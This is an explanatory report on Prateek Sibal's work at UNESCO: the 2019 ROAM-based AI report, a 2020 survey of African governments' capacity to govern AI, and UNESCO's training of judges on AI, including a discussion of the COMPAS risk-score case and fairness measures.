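# Prateek Sibal and UNESCO's work on AI governance capacity and judicial training

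## Prateek Sibal's role at UNESCO and its 2019 report on AI

Prateek Sibal is a programme specialist at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, where he coordinates one department's work on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of that work is capacity building, which here means giving ministries, parliaments and courts the knowledge, staff, procedures and money to govern AI. Many of these institutions are in the Global South, a loose name for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. Sibal co-wrote a UNESCO report on AI policy in 2019 and a survey of 32 African governments in 2021, and he also works on a programme that trains judges.

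Sibal studied economics and public policy. According to *Prateek Sibal*, an undated biography from RegHorizon, which organises AI policy conferences, he previously worked for an Indian member of parliament and as a consultant for Vancouver's city government. He also founded a start-up that aimed to publish books in India's tribal languages. He teaches digital government at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. A second undated RegHorizon biography describes him as a doctoral researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin but doesn't name his subject. ENS-PSL's *Prateek Sibal*, a speaker's page for a conference session in February 2025, still listed him as a programme specialist in UNESCO's Digital Policies and Digital Transformation Section.

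According to RegHorizon, Sibal also sits on the OECD's working group on AI, the African Union's AI working group and a World Bank group on law and technology, and has observer status at the Council of Europe committee that worked on a convention on AI. OECD's *Prateek Sibal* lists him as an observer in two further expert groups, one on AI risk and accountability and one on AI incidents. The Council of Europe convention binds the states that ratify it, whereas UNESCO has adopted no binding instrument on AI.

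### What UNESCO can and cannot do

UNESCO can set standards, publish research, advise governments on request, and train their officials. Sibal and Neupane (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Assessment Survey In Africa*, similarly describe its support as knowledge exchange, standard setting, policy dialogue, capacity building and building networks. UNESCO cannot compel governments to act. Its conventions bind only the states that join them, and its recommendations are not binding, though member states agree to put them before their own authorities and to report on what they have done.

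UNESCO's member states adopted the non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. UNESCO's Social and Human Sciences Sector manages the Recommendation and the national "readiness assessments" that measure a country against it. UNESCO and India's technology ministry launched one such assessment in New Delhi in 2026, as the civil-society project CADE reported in *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

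Sibal works in UNESCO's Communication and Information Sector, which deals mainly with freedom of expression, journalism, access to information and the internet. This focus helps explain why the 2019 report applies to AI a set of principles that UNESCO had devised for the internet.

### The 2019 report and the ROAM principles

UNESCO's *Steering AI and Advanced ICTs for Knowledge Societies* (2019) is a 197-page report on AI and advanced information and communication technologies (ICTs). Xianhong Hu, Bhanu Neupane, Lucia Flores Echaiz, Sibal and Macarena Rivera Lam wrote it together, so its conclusions should not be read as Sibal's personal views. UNESCO presented the report in Berlin on 27 November 2019 at the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting. In the IGF's session transcript, *Formulating Policy Options for Big Data and AI Development* (2019), the presenter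 describes a year of research and a review by 20 international experts. The IGF programme page names Hu as the presenter and Sibal as the online moderator.

The framework is called ROAM, which stands for human Rights, Openness, Accessibility and Multi-stakeholder participation. UNESCO's member states endorsed it for the internet in 2015. Chakchouk (2020), writing as head of the Communication and Information Sector in *Understanding UNESCO’s Internet universality framework*, justified extending it to AI on the grounds that AI has developed within the internet's ecosystem. At the launch, Alex Comninos, a researcher at the think tank Research ICT Africa, gave another reason. He thought ROAM "a lot better" than the then fashionable talk of AI ethics, because human rights law has existed for a very long time and societies have practice in applying it.

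Rights get the most space, about 40 pages compared with 18 for openness. One of the risks under this heading is that automated systems restrict legitimate speech. Online platforms use AI to remove posts that incite hatred or violence, but the authors note in the preview leaflet UNESCO handed out at the launch that these systems have also blocked legitimate expression, and that the channels for redress are poor. They propose that governments create mechanisms for transparency, accountability and redress, and that companies assess how an AI application affects human rights. Hu argued at the launch that a company should make this assessment before it sells a product, or even before it develops one, because some harms are irreversible.

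Openness raises two problems. The first is that some machine-learning systems are too complex for people to understand. The report concedes that disclosure rules clarify what an algorithm is for but do not make it intelligible, and suggests combining disclosure in advance with monitoring of the system's decisions afterwards. The second problem is privacy. Open data sets let newcomers train AI systems, but anyone who combines several of them may be able to identify the people in them. For example, a medical data set without names and a public register with names may both contain birth dates and postcodes, and matching these can link a name to a diagnosis. The report nonetheless recommends that governments open up publicly funded data and source code, and that they regulate monopolies.

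On accessibility, the report warns that data and skilled workers are concentrated in too few hands and places. Technology firms train their algorithms on large stores of user data that start-ups cannot obtain, and research centres in a few places draw skilled people away from everywhere else. The report recommends shared pools of data, subsidies for specialised computing hardware, affordable bandwidth and training in coding. It also calls for better media and information literacy, because AI is hardly accessible to people who do not understand how they interact with it. Jai Vipra, then a researcher at the Indian organisation IT for Change, welcomed the shared pools and pointed out that technology companies' exclusive control of data seemed inconsistent with the demand for governments to open theirs.

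Multi-stakeholder governance is rule-making in which governments, companies, researchers and civil society all take part. The report warns that without it, governments and companies could make decisions about a complex and uncertain technology "in ignorance". For example, a company's terms of service bind millions of users who had no say in them. The report proposes that companies consult outsiders on these terms and on operating procedures. It also lists eleven qualities of a good process, nine of them from UNESCO's earlier work on internet governance. It adds "well-informed" and "timely", which suit a field in which regulators tend to know less than companies and act later.

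The launch showed how hard this is to practise. UNESCO had promised a panel that included the private sector and the technical community. Most of the speakers were researchers and policy specialists. A teenage co-founder of a shopping app also spoke, but no large AI developer was on the programme. An audience member, who said they had arrived late, commented that it would have been interesting to hear from the people who build the tools.

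### Africa's gaps

The report also has chapters on gender equality and on Africa, both formal priorities of UNESCO. Sibal and Neupane later wrote that the report found a significant gap in Africa in access to the knowledge, data, education, training and staff that countries need to develop and use AI. According to the preview, speakers of smaller African languages could miss out on speech-to-text and translation software, and many governments had no policy framework for AI.

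The sharpest concern was that outside companies could collect data generated in Africa without benefiting local people, and trade it internationally with too little regard for privacy. Hu told the Berlin audience that Africa could become "a victim" by selling its citizens' personal data to AI companies. A member of parliament in the audience argued that African researchers and firms should have a right to use African data stored in the United States, even if they were not yet ready to exercise it. The two complaints suggest different policies, with Hu's favouring tighter control of data and the parliamentarian's wider access to it.

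### From principles to a national assessment

These principles are too broad to give officials much practical guidance, so between 2016 and 2018 UNESCO turned them into a questionnaire, the ROAM-X indicators. The X stands for cross-cutting matters such as gender, children, sustainable development and trust. Chakchouk counts 303 indicators, 109 of them "core", grouped under 124 questions. Their use is voluntary. The 2019 report recommended using them to map the conditions in which a country develops, applies and governs AI.

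An assessment has eight steps. A country sets up an advisory group drawn from different sectors, assembles a research team and writes a research plan. The team gathers the data, analyses it and drafts a report. Participants at a national workshop then check the findings, and the last step is to monitor whether anything changes.

In Kenya, for example, researchers from the Kenya ICT Action Network (KICTANet), a policy group, drafted the report with heavy input from an advisory board of internet specialists, and the draft went to national validation on 28 February 2020. The team used only the 109 core indicators, and UNESCO's *Assessing Internet Development in Kenya* (2020) acknowledges that these cannot cover every dimension of the country's digital life. According to Chakchouk, the main finding was that Kenyan law provided widely for human rights but the government struggled to implement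 it. The report therefore recommended better enforcement, stronger institutions and more public awareness.

This result is useful because it directs money and attention towards enforcement rather than writing another law. But it is about the internet, not AI. Hu argued for using the indicators on AI because AI needs a robust internet environment to develop. That is true, but the connection is rather indirect. A country could do well on connectivity, free expression and data protection and still have nobody able to audit an algorithm that decides welfare claims.

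Chakchouk, who headed the sector responsible for the assessments, also wrote that their "strong impact on policy improvement has been evident". It was early to say so, since the same article listed only Brazil's assessment as complete, with those of Benin, Senegal, Kenya and Paraguay still awaiting publication. Take-up has grown since. At a later meeting of the forum, a speaker counted 40 national assessments, 17 of them in Africa (IGF, 2024). This count doesn't show what governments did after their assessments.

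### When openness and privacy conflict

The framework faces a harder test when two of its principles conflict and a government must choose between them. Suppose a health ministry holds millions of hospital records that local start-ups want for training a diagnostic system. Publishing the records would serve openness but put privacy at risk, since someone could match them against other data and recover the patients' names.

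UNESCO's 2019 report clearly recognizes the conflict between open data and privacy. Its preview recommends that academics develop open data standards "while safeguarding privacy" but does not explain how. It does not rank the principles or specify how much risk of identification is too much. Chakchouk presents the absence of a ranking as a strength, arguing that the framework protects all rights "in an indivisible manner" and that dialogue among stakeholders can balance their interests. This would help a ministry decide whom to consult, but not how to balance openness against privacy.

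The R of ROAM offers a partial answer. International human rights law lets a state interfere with privacy only if a law permits it, the aim is legitimate, and the interference goes no further than that aim requires. Publishing the hospital records openly would probably fail this test, because the ministry could get most of the same benefit by giving vetted researchers supervised access. So the framework can lead to a decision, though that decision rests almost entirely on human rights law. The conflict is also narrower than it first looks, since Vipra's example of data worth sharing was soil data, which could help farmers choose their crops and exposes no one's private life.

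### What has dated, and which risks the work covers

The report predates the spread of generative AI, systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content on request. Some of it remains relevant, including its concerns about deepfakes, automated disinformation, and the advertising money that data-rich platforms were taking from journalism.

The advice on impact assessment has aged less well. A company can assess a content filter before release because it knows what the filter will do and to whom. But the developer of a general-purpose chatbot cannot list its uses in advance, so a single check before launch covers much less of the risk. The debate over openness has changed too. The preview discusses openness in data, source code, research and markets, but its options do not address whether developers should publish a model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and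 that others need to run it. According to RegHorizon, Sibal has since been part of a working group on how to define open AI at the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which promotes freely available software and data. Generative AI also complicates the case for open data, since developers have trained their models on text and pictures from the open web, often over the objections of the people who made that material.

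UNESCO has updated the indicators, though not the report. The December 2024 revision cut the number of core indicators from 109 to 88, according to *Launch of revised framework* (2024), a post on an information literacy blog. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #77 ROAMX Indicators* (2024), a summary of the session at which UNESCO discussed the revision, lists AI and environmental impact among the new concerns, along with making the assessments easier to carry out.

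Sibal's work on AI risks addresses violations of rights, the exclusion of people and countries from the technology's benefits, and the lack of anyone to hold accountable when a system does harm. In AI4D's *Prateek Sibal from UNESCO and policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an interview conducted at a Nairobi workshop that April, he began with the many people who were still offline and the countries where internet access cost so much that online learning had to run over WhatsApp. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about risks from more advanced systems, such as a loss of human control over them.

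## Measuring what African governments need in order to govern AI

In the Nairobi interview of April 2019, AI4D, an initiative that supports AI research in Africa, asked Sibal to name his ideal project for the continent. He chose "human capacity", which he thought would help governments shape policies and support research centres, and would have "a ripple effect". He added that this "cannot happen overnight".

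If governments need skilled people first, a government without them gains little from adopting a strategy or copying another country's law, because nobody there can adapt or apply it. TechCabal's *Are African governments ready for Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) reports a similar view from the compilers of a readiness ranking, who thought that many sub-Saharan governments should first develop talent and "only then" write and carry out strategies.

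To act on this idea, UNESCO needed to know what governments already had, but information on African AI policy was scarce. Sibal and Neupane therefore carried out a needs assessment, which is a survey of what institutions have and lack, done before designing help for them. Their position in the published survey is slightly softer than Sibal's in the interview. They say governments need both policies and people who can write and implement them, and they put neither first.

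### How the survey worked

The questionnaire had 34 questions on awareness of AI, national priorities, staff, existing laws and partnerships. UNESCO put it online in English and French on 5 March 2020. It sent the link to its National Commissions, the bodies that connect each member state to the organisation, and asked for answers from the authorities that dealt with AI. Governments originally had a month to reply. UNESCO extended the deadline to 30 June because of the pandemic, and 13 of its field offices reminded governments to reply.

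UNESCO received 121 responses, of which only 48 were complete. These came from 32 of Africa's 54 countries. When a country sent several responses, Sibal and Neupane normally took the figures from the ministry responsible for information technology but used written comments from everyone.

| What respondents reported in 2020 | Countries out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Lacked staff to handle the ethical problems of AI | 26 |
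| Had neither the money nor the staff to develop AI standards | 23 |
| Had a legal framework for personal data protection | 22 |
| Lacked both legal frameworks for AI and staff to handle legal questions | 19 |
| Had legal protection against algorithmic discrimination | 9 |
| Had taken steps to train government officials | 5 |
| Had taken steps to train judges | 2 |
| Had taken steps to train members of parliament | 1 |
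| Wanted training for government officials | 25 |
| Wanted training for parliaments | 29 |
| Wanted training for the judiciary | 29 |

These figures give Sibal's argument some support. Besides the 19 countries that lacked both laws and legal staff, another eight had legal frameworks but too few people to deal with the legal problems of AI. More countries were therefore short of staff (27) than of laws (22).

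The survey also asked officials to rate 13 possible priorities by importance and urgency. Data protection came first, with 23 countries calling it both urgent and important, and economic growth followed with 22. Measures against discrimination by AI systems came last, with seven. Training in AI and human rights would fill a gap that officials reported, but many of them considered it more urgent to benefit from the technology.

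### The remedies

Many of Sibal and Neupane's recommendations concern how help reaches governments. They cite the UN Secretary-General's complaint that digital capacity building "has been supply-driven as opposed to needs-based", meaning that donors offer the courses they already have instead of designing support around gaps that governments have identified. With needs-based help, a country that has a data protection law but no one to enforce it would get training for the regulator's staff, not another workshop on drafting laws.

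They also propose regional working groups, which member states would lead in collaboration with the African Union and Africa's regional economic blocs. Governments with the same priority, such as data protection, could compare what has worked and perhaps bring their rules closer together.

Another proposal is triangular cooperation. A country with relevant experience, usually also a developing country (the pivot), helps another (the beneficiary), and a donor or international organisation (the facilitator) pays for or organises the exchange. Egypt, for instance, had set up a national AI council that brought together ministries including defence, planning and higher education. Egyptian officials could advise Zambia's while a European donor covered the costs. This is attractive because the advice comes from people who have worked under similar constraints.

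None of these recommendations has a budget or a deadline. Sibal and Neupane address them jointly to intergovernmental bodies, development organisations and member states, so no one in particular is responsible for carrying them out.

### How far to trust the numbers

The survey's main weakness is who answered it. The results for 25 of the 32 countries each come from a single questionnaire. A university was the only respondent for Benin, the Comoros, Eswatini and Rwanda, and in Eswatini the university's department of journalism answered. Equatorial Guinea's answers came from its ministry for culture, tourism and the arts. In three other countries, the only reply came from the National Commission for UNESCO.

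This affects the results on training for legislators and judges. Only Equatorial Guinea reported training legislators, and only Equatorial Guinea and Rwanda reported training judges, so every positive answer about parliaments and courts came from a culture ministry or a university. The true figures could be zero, but they could also be higher than reported, since a journalism department may not know what its country's courts have done.

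The figure of 26 is also probably too low, because the countries assessed themselves and people need some expertise to notice that they lack it. Egypt, which had its national council and was already training officials, reported a shortage of staff for AI ethics, while Equatorial Guinea, Togo and Sudan reported no shortage.

The count of national strategies is the least reliable result. Sibal and Neupane list 13 countries as having launched AI strategies, including Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe, but elsewhere they report that those three were still working on strategy and policy. Ten of the 13 also told UNESCO that they had not yet developed a coordinated response across ministries, which is one of the main purposes of a national strategy.

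Independent counts from the period are far lower. In the 2020 Government AI Readiness Index, Mauritius was the only country in sub-Saharan Africa with a published AI strategy, according to Connecting Africa's *Mauritius, Egypt and SA are Africa's most AI ready*. Mauritius did not answer UNESCO's survey, so by the index's count, none of the 12 sub-Saharan countries on UNESCO's list had a published strategy. An article on ICTworks, a site about technology and development, describes the later strategies of Senegal, Benin and Rwanda as the first in mainland sub-Saharan Africa.

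*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) also counts 13 African countries with AI strategies or draft policies, but as of July 2025. Only Egypt, Ghana, Senegal and Zambia appear on both lists. Some respondents in 2020 may have counted drafts, or general digital plans that mention AI. The Republic of the Congo, for example, cited its Vision Congo Digital 2025.

The demand for help may also be inflated. All 32 countries asked UNESCO to help them build capacity, but they were answering UNESCO's own survey and gave up nothing by requesting help. The results don't show whether a government would have preferred a course for judges to faster internet connections or the salary of a data protection inspector. Respondents were somewhat selective, since only 17 asked for help with gender equality.

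Sibal and Neupane acknowledge that respondents differed in how much they knew, and that 32 countries do not give a complete picture of the continent. They also note that they did not examine whether the 22 data protection laws were fit for AI. The published table of respondents adds up to 46 questionnaires instead of 48.

Even accurate answers would describe institutions, not how well people are protected. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) makes this criticism of national cybersecurity scores, which record what officials and other institutional representatives can attest to, and extends it to AI. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but the paper describes a household in Amman where a domestic worker may not know that the living-room camera streams to someone's phone, and would have nowhere obvious to complain if she objected.

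The general finding of a shortage is still credible because it agrees with outside evidence. The 2020 readiness index also found that African governments had done little to prepare legal and ethical frameworks for AI. The exact counts are much less reliable, especially for the few countries that reported having something in place.

### Language data and civil servants

Some of UNESCO's response was already under way when the survey came out. Sixteen countries had reported having neither data sets for training AI systems nor the people to create them. *AI4D* (Siminyu, Kalipe and colleagues, 2021) describes one project aimed at this gap, the AI4D African Language Program. Sibal and Neupane are two of the paper's 18 authors.

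The programme began with an open contest for data sets, which drew 52 submissions in 15 African languages. The organisers then gave nine of the best teams grants and mentoring for three to four months. These teams produced at least nine open data sets, including translations for Yoruba and Twi, recorded speech in Wolof and classified news articles in Chichewa. Finally, the organisers used the data in machine-learning competitions, so that entrants would build basic models that others could improve. One competition, on detecting sentiment in Tunisian social media posts, attracted 733 participants.

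The teams had problems that training alone would not have solved. Many of the languages have no standard spelling, so the researchers worked with bodies such as the Ewe Academy in Togo to make their texts consistent. Some of the voice actors dropped out, largely because the project could not pay them enough, and the teams had to start those recordings again. The best contest entries came from people who already had experience in language technology research. The data sets are useful to anyone building tools for these languages, but they don't help a government regulate AI.

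UNESCO's work on civil servants is closer to that aim. Its *Torchbearers of Digital Governance in Africa*, for which Sibal is the contact, uses the survey to argue for a competency framework, a list of what officials should know and be able to do. Four other authors wrote the framework for a UN working group that UNESCO co-chaired with Nokia. The framework covers planning, the use of data, and management, and much of it concerns using digital technology well. The part most relevant to governing AI covers checking projects against human rights standards, foreseeing legal problems and drafting rules.

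The framework advises governments to begin with a national strategy for AI and digital transformation, and then plan how to strengthen particular skills. The readiness ranking recommended the opposite order. There is a practical case for starting with strategy, since a ministry can hardly decide whom to train until it knows what it wants them to do. But if Sibal was right in 2019, the officials writing that strategy would lack the skills it is meant to provide. The article does not report how many civil servants have been trained, or what they did differently afterwards.

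### From 2020 to 2026

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) provides a better measure of where governments stand now. Researchers in 135 countries looked for public evidence of laws, policies and action between November 2023 and September 2025, rather than asking governments to assess themselves, and reviewers checked what they found. The index draws on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Canada's International Development Research Centre helped fund both the index and the 2020 survey.

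The index covers 17 policy areas, such as children's rights, safety and public procurement. Between its two editions, the average number of areas that a Global South country addressed rose by 83%, from 2.5 to 4.7. The average for the Global North rose by 35%, from 8.2 to 11.1. The South's percentage growth was higher partly because it started from a lower number, and the gap between the two widened from 5.7 areas to 6.4.

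Most of the new coverage in the South has no legal force. Global South countries used non-binding instruments, such as strategies or guidelines, in 78% of the cases where they addressed a policy area, compared with 42% in the North. Between the editions, Northern countries accounted for 67 of the 76 cases in which rules became enforceable, and 51 of those 67 came from the European Union's AI Act. One African exception is Ethiopia's 2024 data protection law, which lets people contest fully automated decisions and ask for a human to intervene.

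Implementation lags as well. Adams and colleagues found evidence that governments were acting on their frameworks in 45% of cases in the South and 66% in the North. Worldwide, training courses and workshops were the most common form of action, found in 70 countries. Only 28 countries had an independent oversight body for AI, and 22 had a system for monitoring and evaluation. The training figure does not show that there is enough training, since a single workshop would put a country among the 70.

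### Is training the bottleneck?

Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues in a foreword to the index that rules are weak because governments in the Global South lack bargaining power, not capacity. They depend on foreign technology that they cannot yet replace. He also accuses funders, his own field, of giving more money to literacy campaigns and conferences than to oversight bodies and ways for people to seek redress, because campaigns and conferences are easy to measure and upset few people.

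Dhar's evidence is that some of these countries have written strong laws. Peru has binding rules that cover 13 of the index's policy areas, and Uruguay gives platform workers the right to a written explanation when an algorithm suspends or dismisses them. These examples show that legal skill exists in the South, but they also count against his explanation, since both countries legislated despite depending on foreign technology. Robert Opp of the UN Development Programme seems closer to the truth in another foreword, where he lists bargaining power as one of several constraints, alongside finance, infrastructure and the technical ability to evaluate AI systems.

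Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, focus on the lack of independent checks. They found fewer than 20 published audits or assessments of working AI systems across the Global South in ten years, and no fully published audit for sub-Saharan Africa. They see funding as the root problem because "capacity follows funded demand", meaning that auditors will acquire the skills once someone requires audits and pays for them. They want development banks and charities to make independent evaluation a condition of their grants and loans. Galdon Clavell and Magaard belong to an organisation that carries out such audits and would stand to gain from this, but their cases are persuasive.

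One audit examined a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for risk so that local offices could decide which families to help first. Its developers reported a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect, for how well it ranked children by risk. But at the threshold the offices used, the system missed about a quarter of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. It also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its training data included none. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. The auditors had the skills and the data, but no power to make the findings public. In India, Amnesty International tried to audit a system that the state of Telangana uses to link welfare records, but could not get access to it.

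Training can also fail because the people who receive it leave. Okolo and Raji describe how technology companies in richer countries offer salaries and equipment that employers elsewhere cannot match. A ministry that trains a good data scientist may be preparing her for a job abroad. Local research centres and properly paid posts would give skilled people a reason to stay. Sibal's 2019 answer included support for research centres, and 22 of the 32 countries in his survey reported limited research facilities and too few researchers. His idea of capacity was therefore broader than courses, although courses are easier for UNESCO to provide.

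Skills still matter where governments are writing binding rules. A bill before Nigeria's House of Representatives would require risk assessments for AI, but Okolo and Raji note that it lacks technical detail and does not distinguish between levels of risk. A chatbot that gives tourist information could face the same duties as a system that decides who receives welfare. Legislators and their staff could fix this if they understood the technology better, and 29 countries asked for help of this kind.

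The evidence suggests that training helps most when trainees have a mandate to use it. Officials trained to question an algorithm's accuracy can do little if the vendor is free to refuse them the data. A new regulator with the right to demand that data would need the same training immediately, and would have a budget and a reason to keep the people it trained.

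## Training judges in AI and the rule of law

Unlike many newly trained officials, judges already have the authority to order a ministry or a company to disclose how a system works, and to stop its use. *Global Toolkit on AI and the Rule of Law for the Judiciary* (Stankovich, Feldfeber and colleagues, 2023), UNESCO's main manual for training judges, describes a 2020 case in which a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch government to stop using SyRI, a system that combined data from several agencies to pick out people to investigate for welfare fraud. The court relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

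AI also enters courts as evidence. After an armed robbery in New Jersey in 2019, a facial recognition search led police to Francisco Arteaga, and the trial court refused his request for details of the software. Some judges use AI themselves. In January 2023, a Colombian judge revealed that he had consulted ChatGPT on whether an insurer should cover all of an autistic child's treatment costs. A judge who doesn't know that chatbots can invent convincing precedents may rely on a fake one.

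Courts usually learn about unfamiliar technology from expert witnesses, but many defendants cannot afford one. The judge may then be the only person in the courtroom able to question the software, which is one reason judges need training of their own.

### From press freedom to AI

UNESCO began its Judges' Initiative in 2014 to teach judges, prosecutors, lawyers and others in the justice system, whom it calls "judicial operators", about freedom of expression, access to information and the safety of journalists. That work continues with the *UNESCO-Oxford Multilingual Massive Open Online Course (MOOC) on Freedom of Expression* (Oxford Faculty of Law, 2026), which is open for registration in seven languages. In 2022 UNESCO added a programme on AI that builds on the same human rights law.

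Stankovich and colleagues present this programme as a response to two surveys. In Sibal and Neupane's survey, nearly all the African governments that replied asked for judicial training. The second survey, which UNESCO ran through the initiative's alumni network, covered judicial actors in 100 countries and found that they needed to better understand how courts use AI and what it means for the law. Alumni of UNESCO's training are probably keener on more of it than the average judge.

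UNESCO had also started work before the second survey could have influenced its decision to train judges. In 2021, Sibal and Neupane listed training modules on AI for judges among UNESCO's ongoing activities. The survey therefore probably affected the content of the training more than the decision to offer it.

Sibal has mainly organised the work. The toolkit credits him and three colleagues with project management and coordination, not authorship. He was also an organiser and speaker at a session on chatbots in court, IGF's *Guidelines for the Judiciary on the Use of Generative AI* (2023), where Stankovich spoke too.

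### Two online courses

The programme's first product was a free online course with unlimited enrolment (a MOOC), which UNESCO developed with The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, and launched in early 2022. The National Judicial College in the United States, the Brazilian research centre Cetic.br and the engineering association IEEE supported the course. The Open Society Foundations and a UNESCO fund for freedom of expression paid for it. According to IndiaAI, the course came out in seven languages and had 20 speakers, including sitting judges from supreme courts and human rights courts.

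IAU's *Unesco MOOC Artificial Intelligence and The Rule of Law* describes an introductory course of six modules. According to the European Training Platform, the course starts with global trends and access to justice in Africa, then turns to the benefits and risks of AI in courts and to online dispute resolution, with case studies from British Columbia and China. Later modules deal with biased algorithms and human rights.

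The course does not cover how AI affects substantive law, according to UNESCO's leaflet, *MOOC on Artificial Intelligence the Rule of Law* (2022). A judge could learn how a lending algorithm comes to discriminate, but not whether the bank or the software developer should be liable for it. The course also came out months before ChatGPT, so it could not prepare judges for a tool many of them would soon try.

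UNESCO and its partners do not appear to have published enrolment or completion figures for this course. Completion figures would be more useful, since most people who sign up for free online courses never finish them.

A second course, *AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*, followed in 2026. UNESCO developed it with three parts of the University of Oxford and support from the European Union. Pingen (2026), in *Course on AI, Justice, and the Rule of Law*, says it takes about 18 hours of self-paced study, with practical exercises and discussions of realistic scenarios. It covers how to evaluate AI outputs that a party presents in court and avoid relying on them too much. The course began in English, with French and Spanish versions due from June. Exeter College (2026) reports that it is free to "up to 100,000 judges and judicial professionals across 100 countries", a figure that refers to places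 offered rather than enrolments.

### How a trainer uses the toolkit

The toolkit appeared in 2023 as a draft for piloting, with funding from the European Commission. Miriam Stankovich, a digital policy specialist based in the United States, wrote most of it. Ivana Feldfeber, Yasmín Quiroga and Marianela Ciolfi Felice contributed the section on bias and gender, and Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria wrote the section on African courts. The toolkit is 212 pages long and has four modules, which cover how AI works, how courts use it, the legal and ethical problems it raises, and its effects on human rights.

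A trainer starts by sending participants a questionnaire about their experience and the modules they would find most useful. The authors recommend a workshop of at least three days, or four for people new to human rights law. In their model agenda, the first day covers the technology and its uses in courts. One example is VICTOR, a system at Brazil's Supreme Court that identifies appeals of general importance, a task that used to take court staff about 40 minutes per case. The second day covers accountability, case law and an exercise in assessing an AI system's ethical impact. The third is mostly about human rights.

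Participants also decide invented cases under their own country's law. In one, a lender's software has rejected an African American man's mortgage application. The lender argues that the software ignores race, while the applicant's expert testifies that its training data were biased.

The agenda is too full, with one session covering ten court cases in 90 minutes, or nine minutes each. Six of the ten are American and none comes from Africa, Asia or Latin America, although UNESCO has run much of its training in those regions. Several of the American cases depend on a defendant's right to inspect source code, and the rules on this differ a lot between legal systems. The toolkit is not meant to be prescriptive, so trainers can, and probably should, substitute local cases.

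### A risk score at sentencing

The toolkit includes *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case. A court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing that COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, had rated him high risk. The developer, Northpointe, refused to reveal its method to Loomis or the court, and he argued that using the score violated his right to due process.

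The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument in 2016 but restricted how judges may use the program. They may not rely on the score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and they must give separate reasons for the sentence. The report containing the score must also carry a five-part warning about its limitations. The US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

These restrictions work only if a judge who reads "high risk" can set it aside. Stankovich and colleagues warn elsewhere of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer uncritically, which is likely to be worse in overloaded courts. They leave open whether the score should have played even a minor role.

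Their questions for judges, many of them from a Stanford Law School project, begin with the data. A judge should find out where and when the developer collected the data, and whether they include people who were in jail awaiting trial. A person in jail cannot miss a court date, so the data do not show what he would have done if released. A judge should also ask whether the model counts arrests that never led to a conviction, because people in heavily policed neighbourhoods have more of these arrests for the same behaviour. Canada's Supreme Court raised a related problem in *Ewert v. Canada*, where it held that a tool developed on the majority population may be inaccurate for minorities.

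A judge should also ask what the score predicts. Some tools combine missed hearings and new crimes into a single measure of failure. A forgetful defendant who might need only a text message reminder could then get the same score as a violent one.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined about 7,000 COMPAS scores from Florida. Only 20% of the people the program predicted would commit violent crimes did so. Black defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled as future criminals, and white defendants were more likely to be wrongly labelled as low risk. Northpointe replied that the analysis used faulty statistics. The toolkit's case study reports both positions but does not explain that they can rest on different measures of fairness and so can both be right.

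Suppose a tool scores two groups of 100 people. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will. The tool labels 50 people in A as high risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in B, of whom 12 reoffend. A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, since 60% of the people who receive it reoffend. But the tool wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in A who do not reoffend (40%), compared with 8 of the 80 in B (10%). When one group reoffends more often than the other, an imperfect tool generally cannot equalise both measures.

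A judge therefore needs to know more than whether a tool is "accurate". For a defendant who would not have reoffended, the second measure matters most, because he can lose his freedom if the tool wrongly predicts that he will. The toolkit's list includes a question about whether anyone has tested the tool on new data and separately by race and gender, which would produce the figures needed for this comparison.

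The last group of questions concerns explanation and the right to challenge. In one exercise, participants discuss whether a defendant can contest a score if he sees only the program's inputs and outputs, and whether he should also learn its margin of error. Courts have disagreed about how much the defence may see. In *People v. Chubbs* (2015), a California appeals court let the developer of DNA-matching software keep its source code secret. In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey court later gave the defence access to the same company's code under a confidentiality order. The New Jersey approach seems better because it lets the defence look for errors without revealing the code to competitors.

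Secret programs may not be much more accurate than public ones. The toolkit describes a model by Angelino and colleagues that uses a few published rules about age, sex and criminal record to predict rearrest. It was as accurate as COMPAS, so a judge could reasonably ask why a court needs a secret program.

### Workshops in Costa Rica, Doha and Bangkok

UNESCO's *Pilot Training for the Justice Sector in Latin America* (2023) lists a three-day trial of the toolkit in Costa Rica in November of that year. Qatar's justice ministry co-organised a longer workshop in Doha in December 2024. Practice Source's *Judicial Professionals from the Arab Region Trained on Artificial Intelligence* reports that 34 judges and prosecutors attended from ten countries, including Algeria, Egypt, Iraq and Lebanon.

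In November 2025, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) and the Thailand Institute of Justice held a three-day workshop in Bangkok. Digital Watch's *Judges in Asia join UNESCO-led training on ethical AI in justice* (2025) announced participants from 11 countries, but UNDP's *Strengthening Judicial Capacity on the Ethical and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 27 judges from 13 countries attended. Experts presented examples of AI in justice systems around the world, and the judges discussed how to apply it in line with human rights. UNDP published its account about a month later, too early to know whether any of the judges had changed how they work.

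The Doha and Bangkok workshops trained 61 people in total. Workshops of this size can reach many judges only if participants teach others or national judicial schools adopt the material. The toolkit's intended users include judicial training institutions.

### How many people have taken AI training

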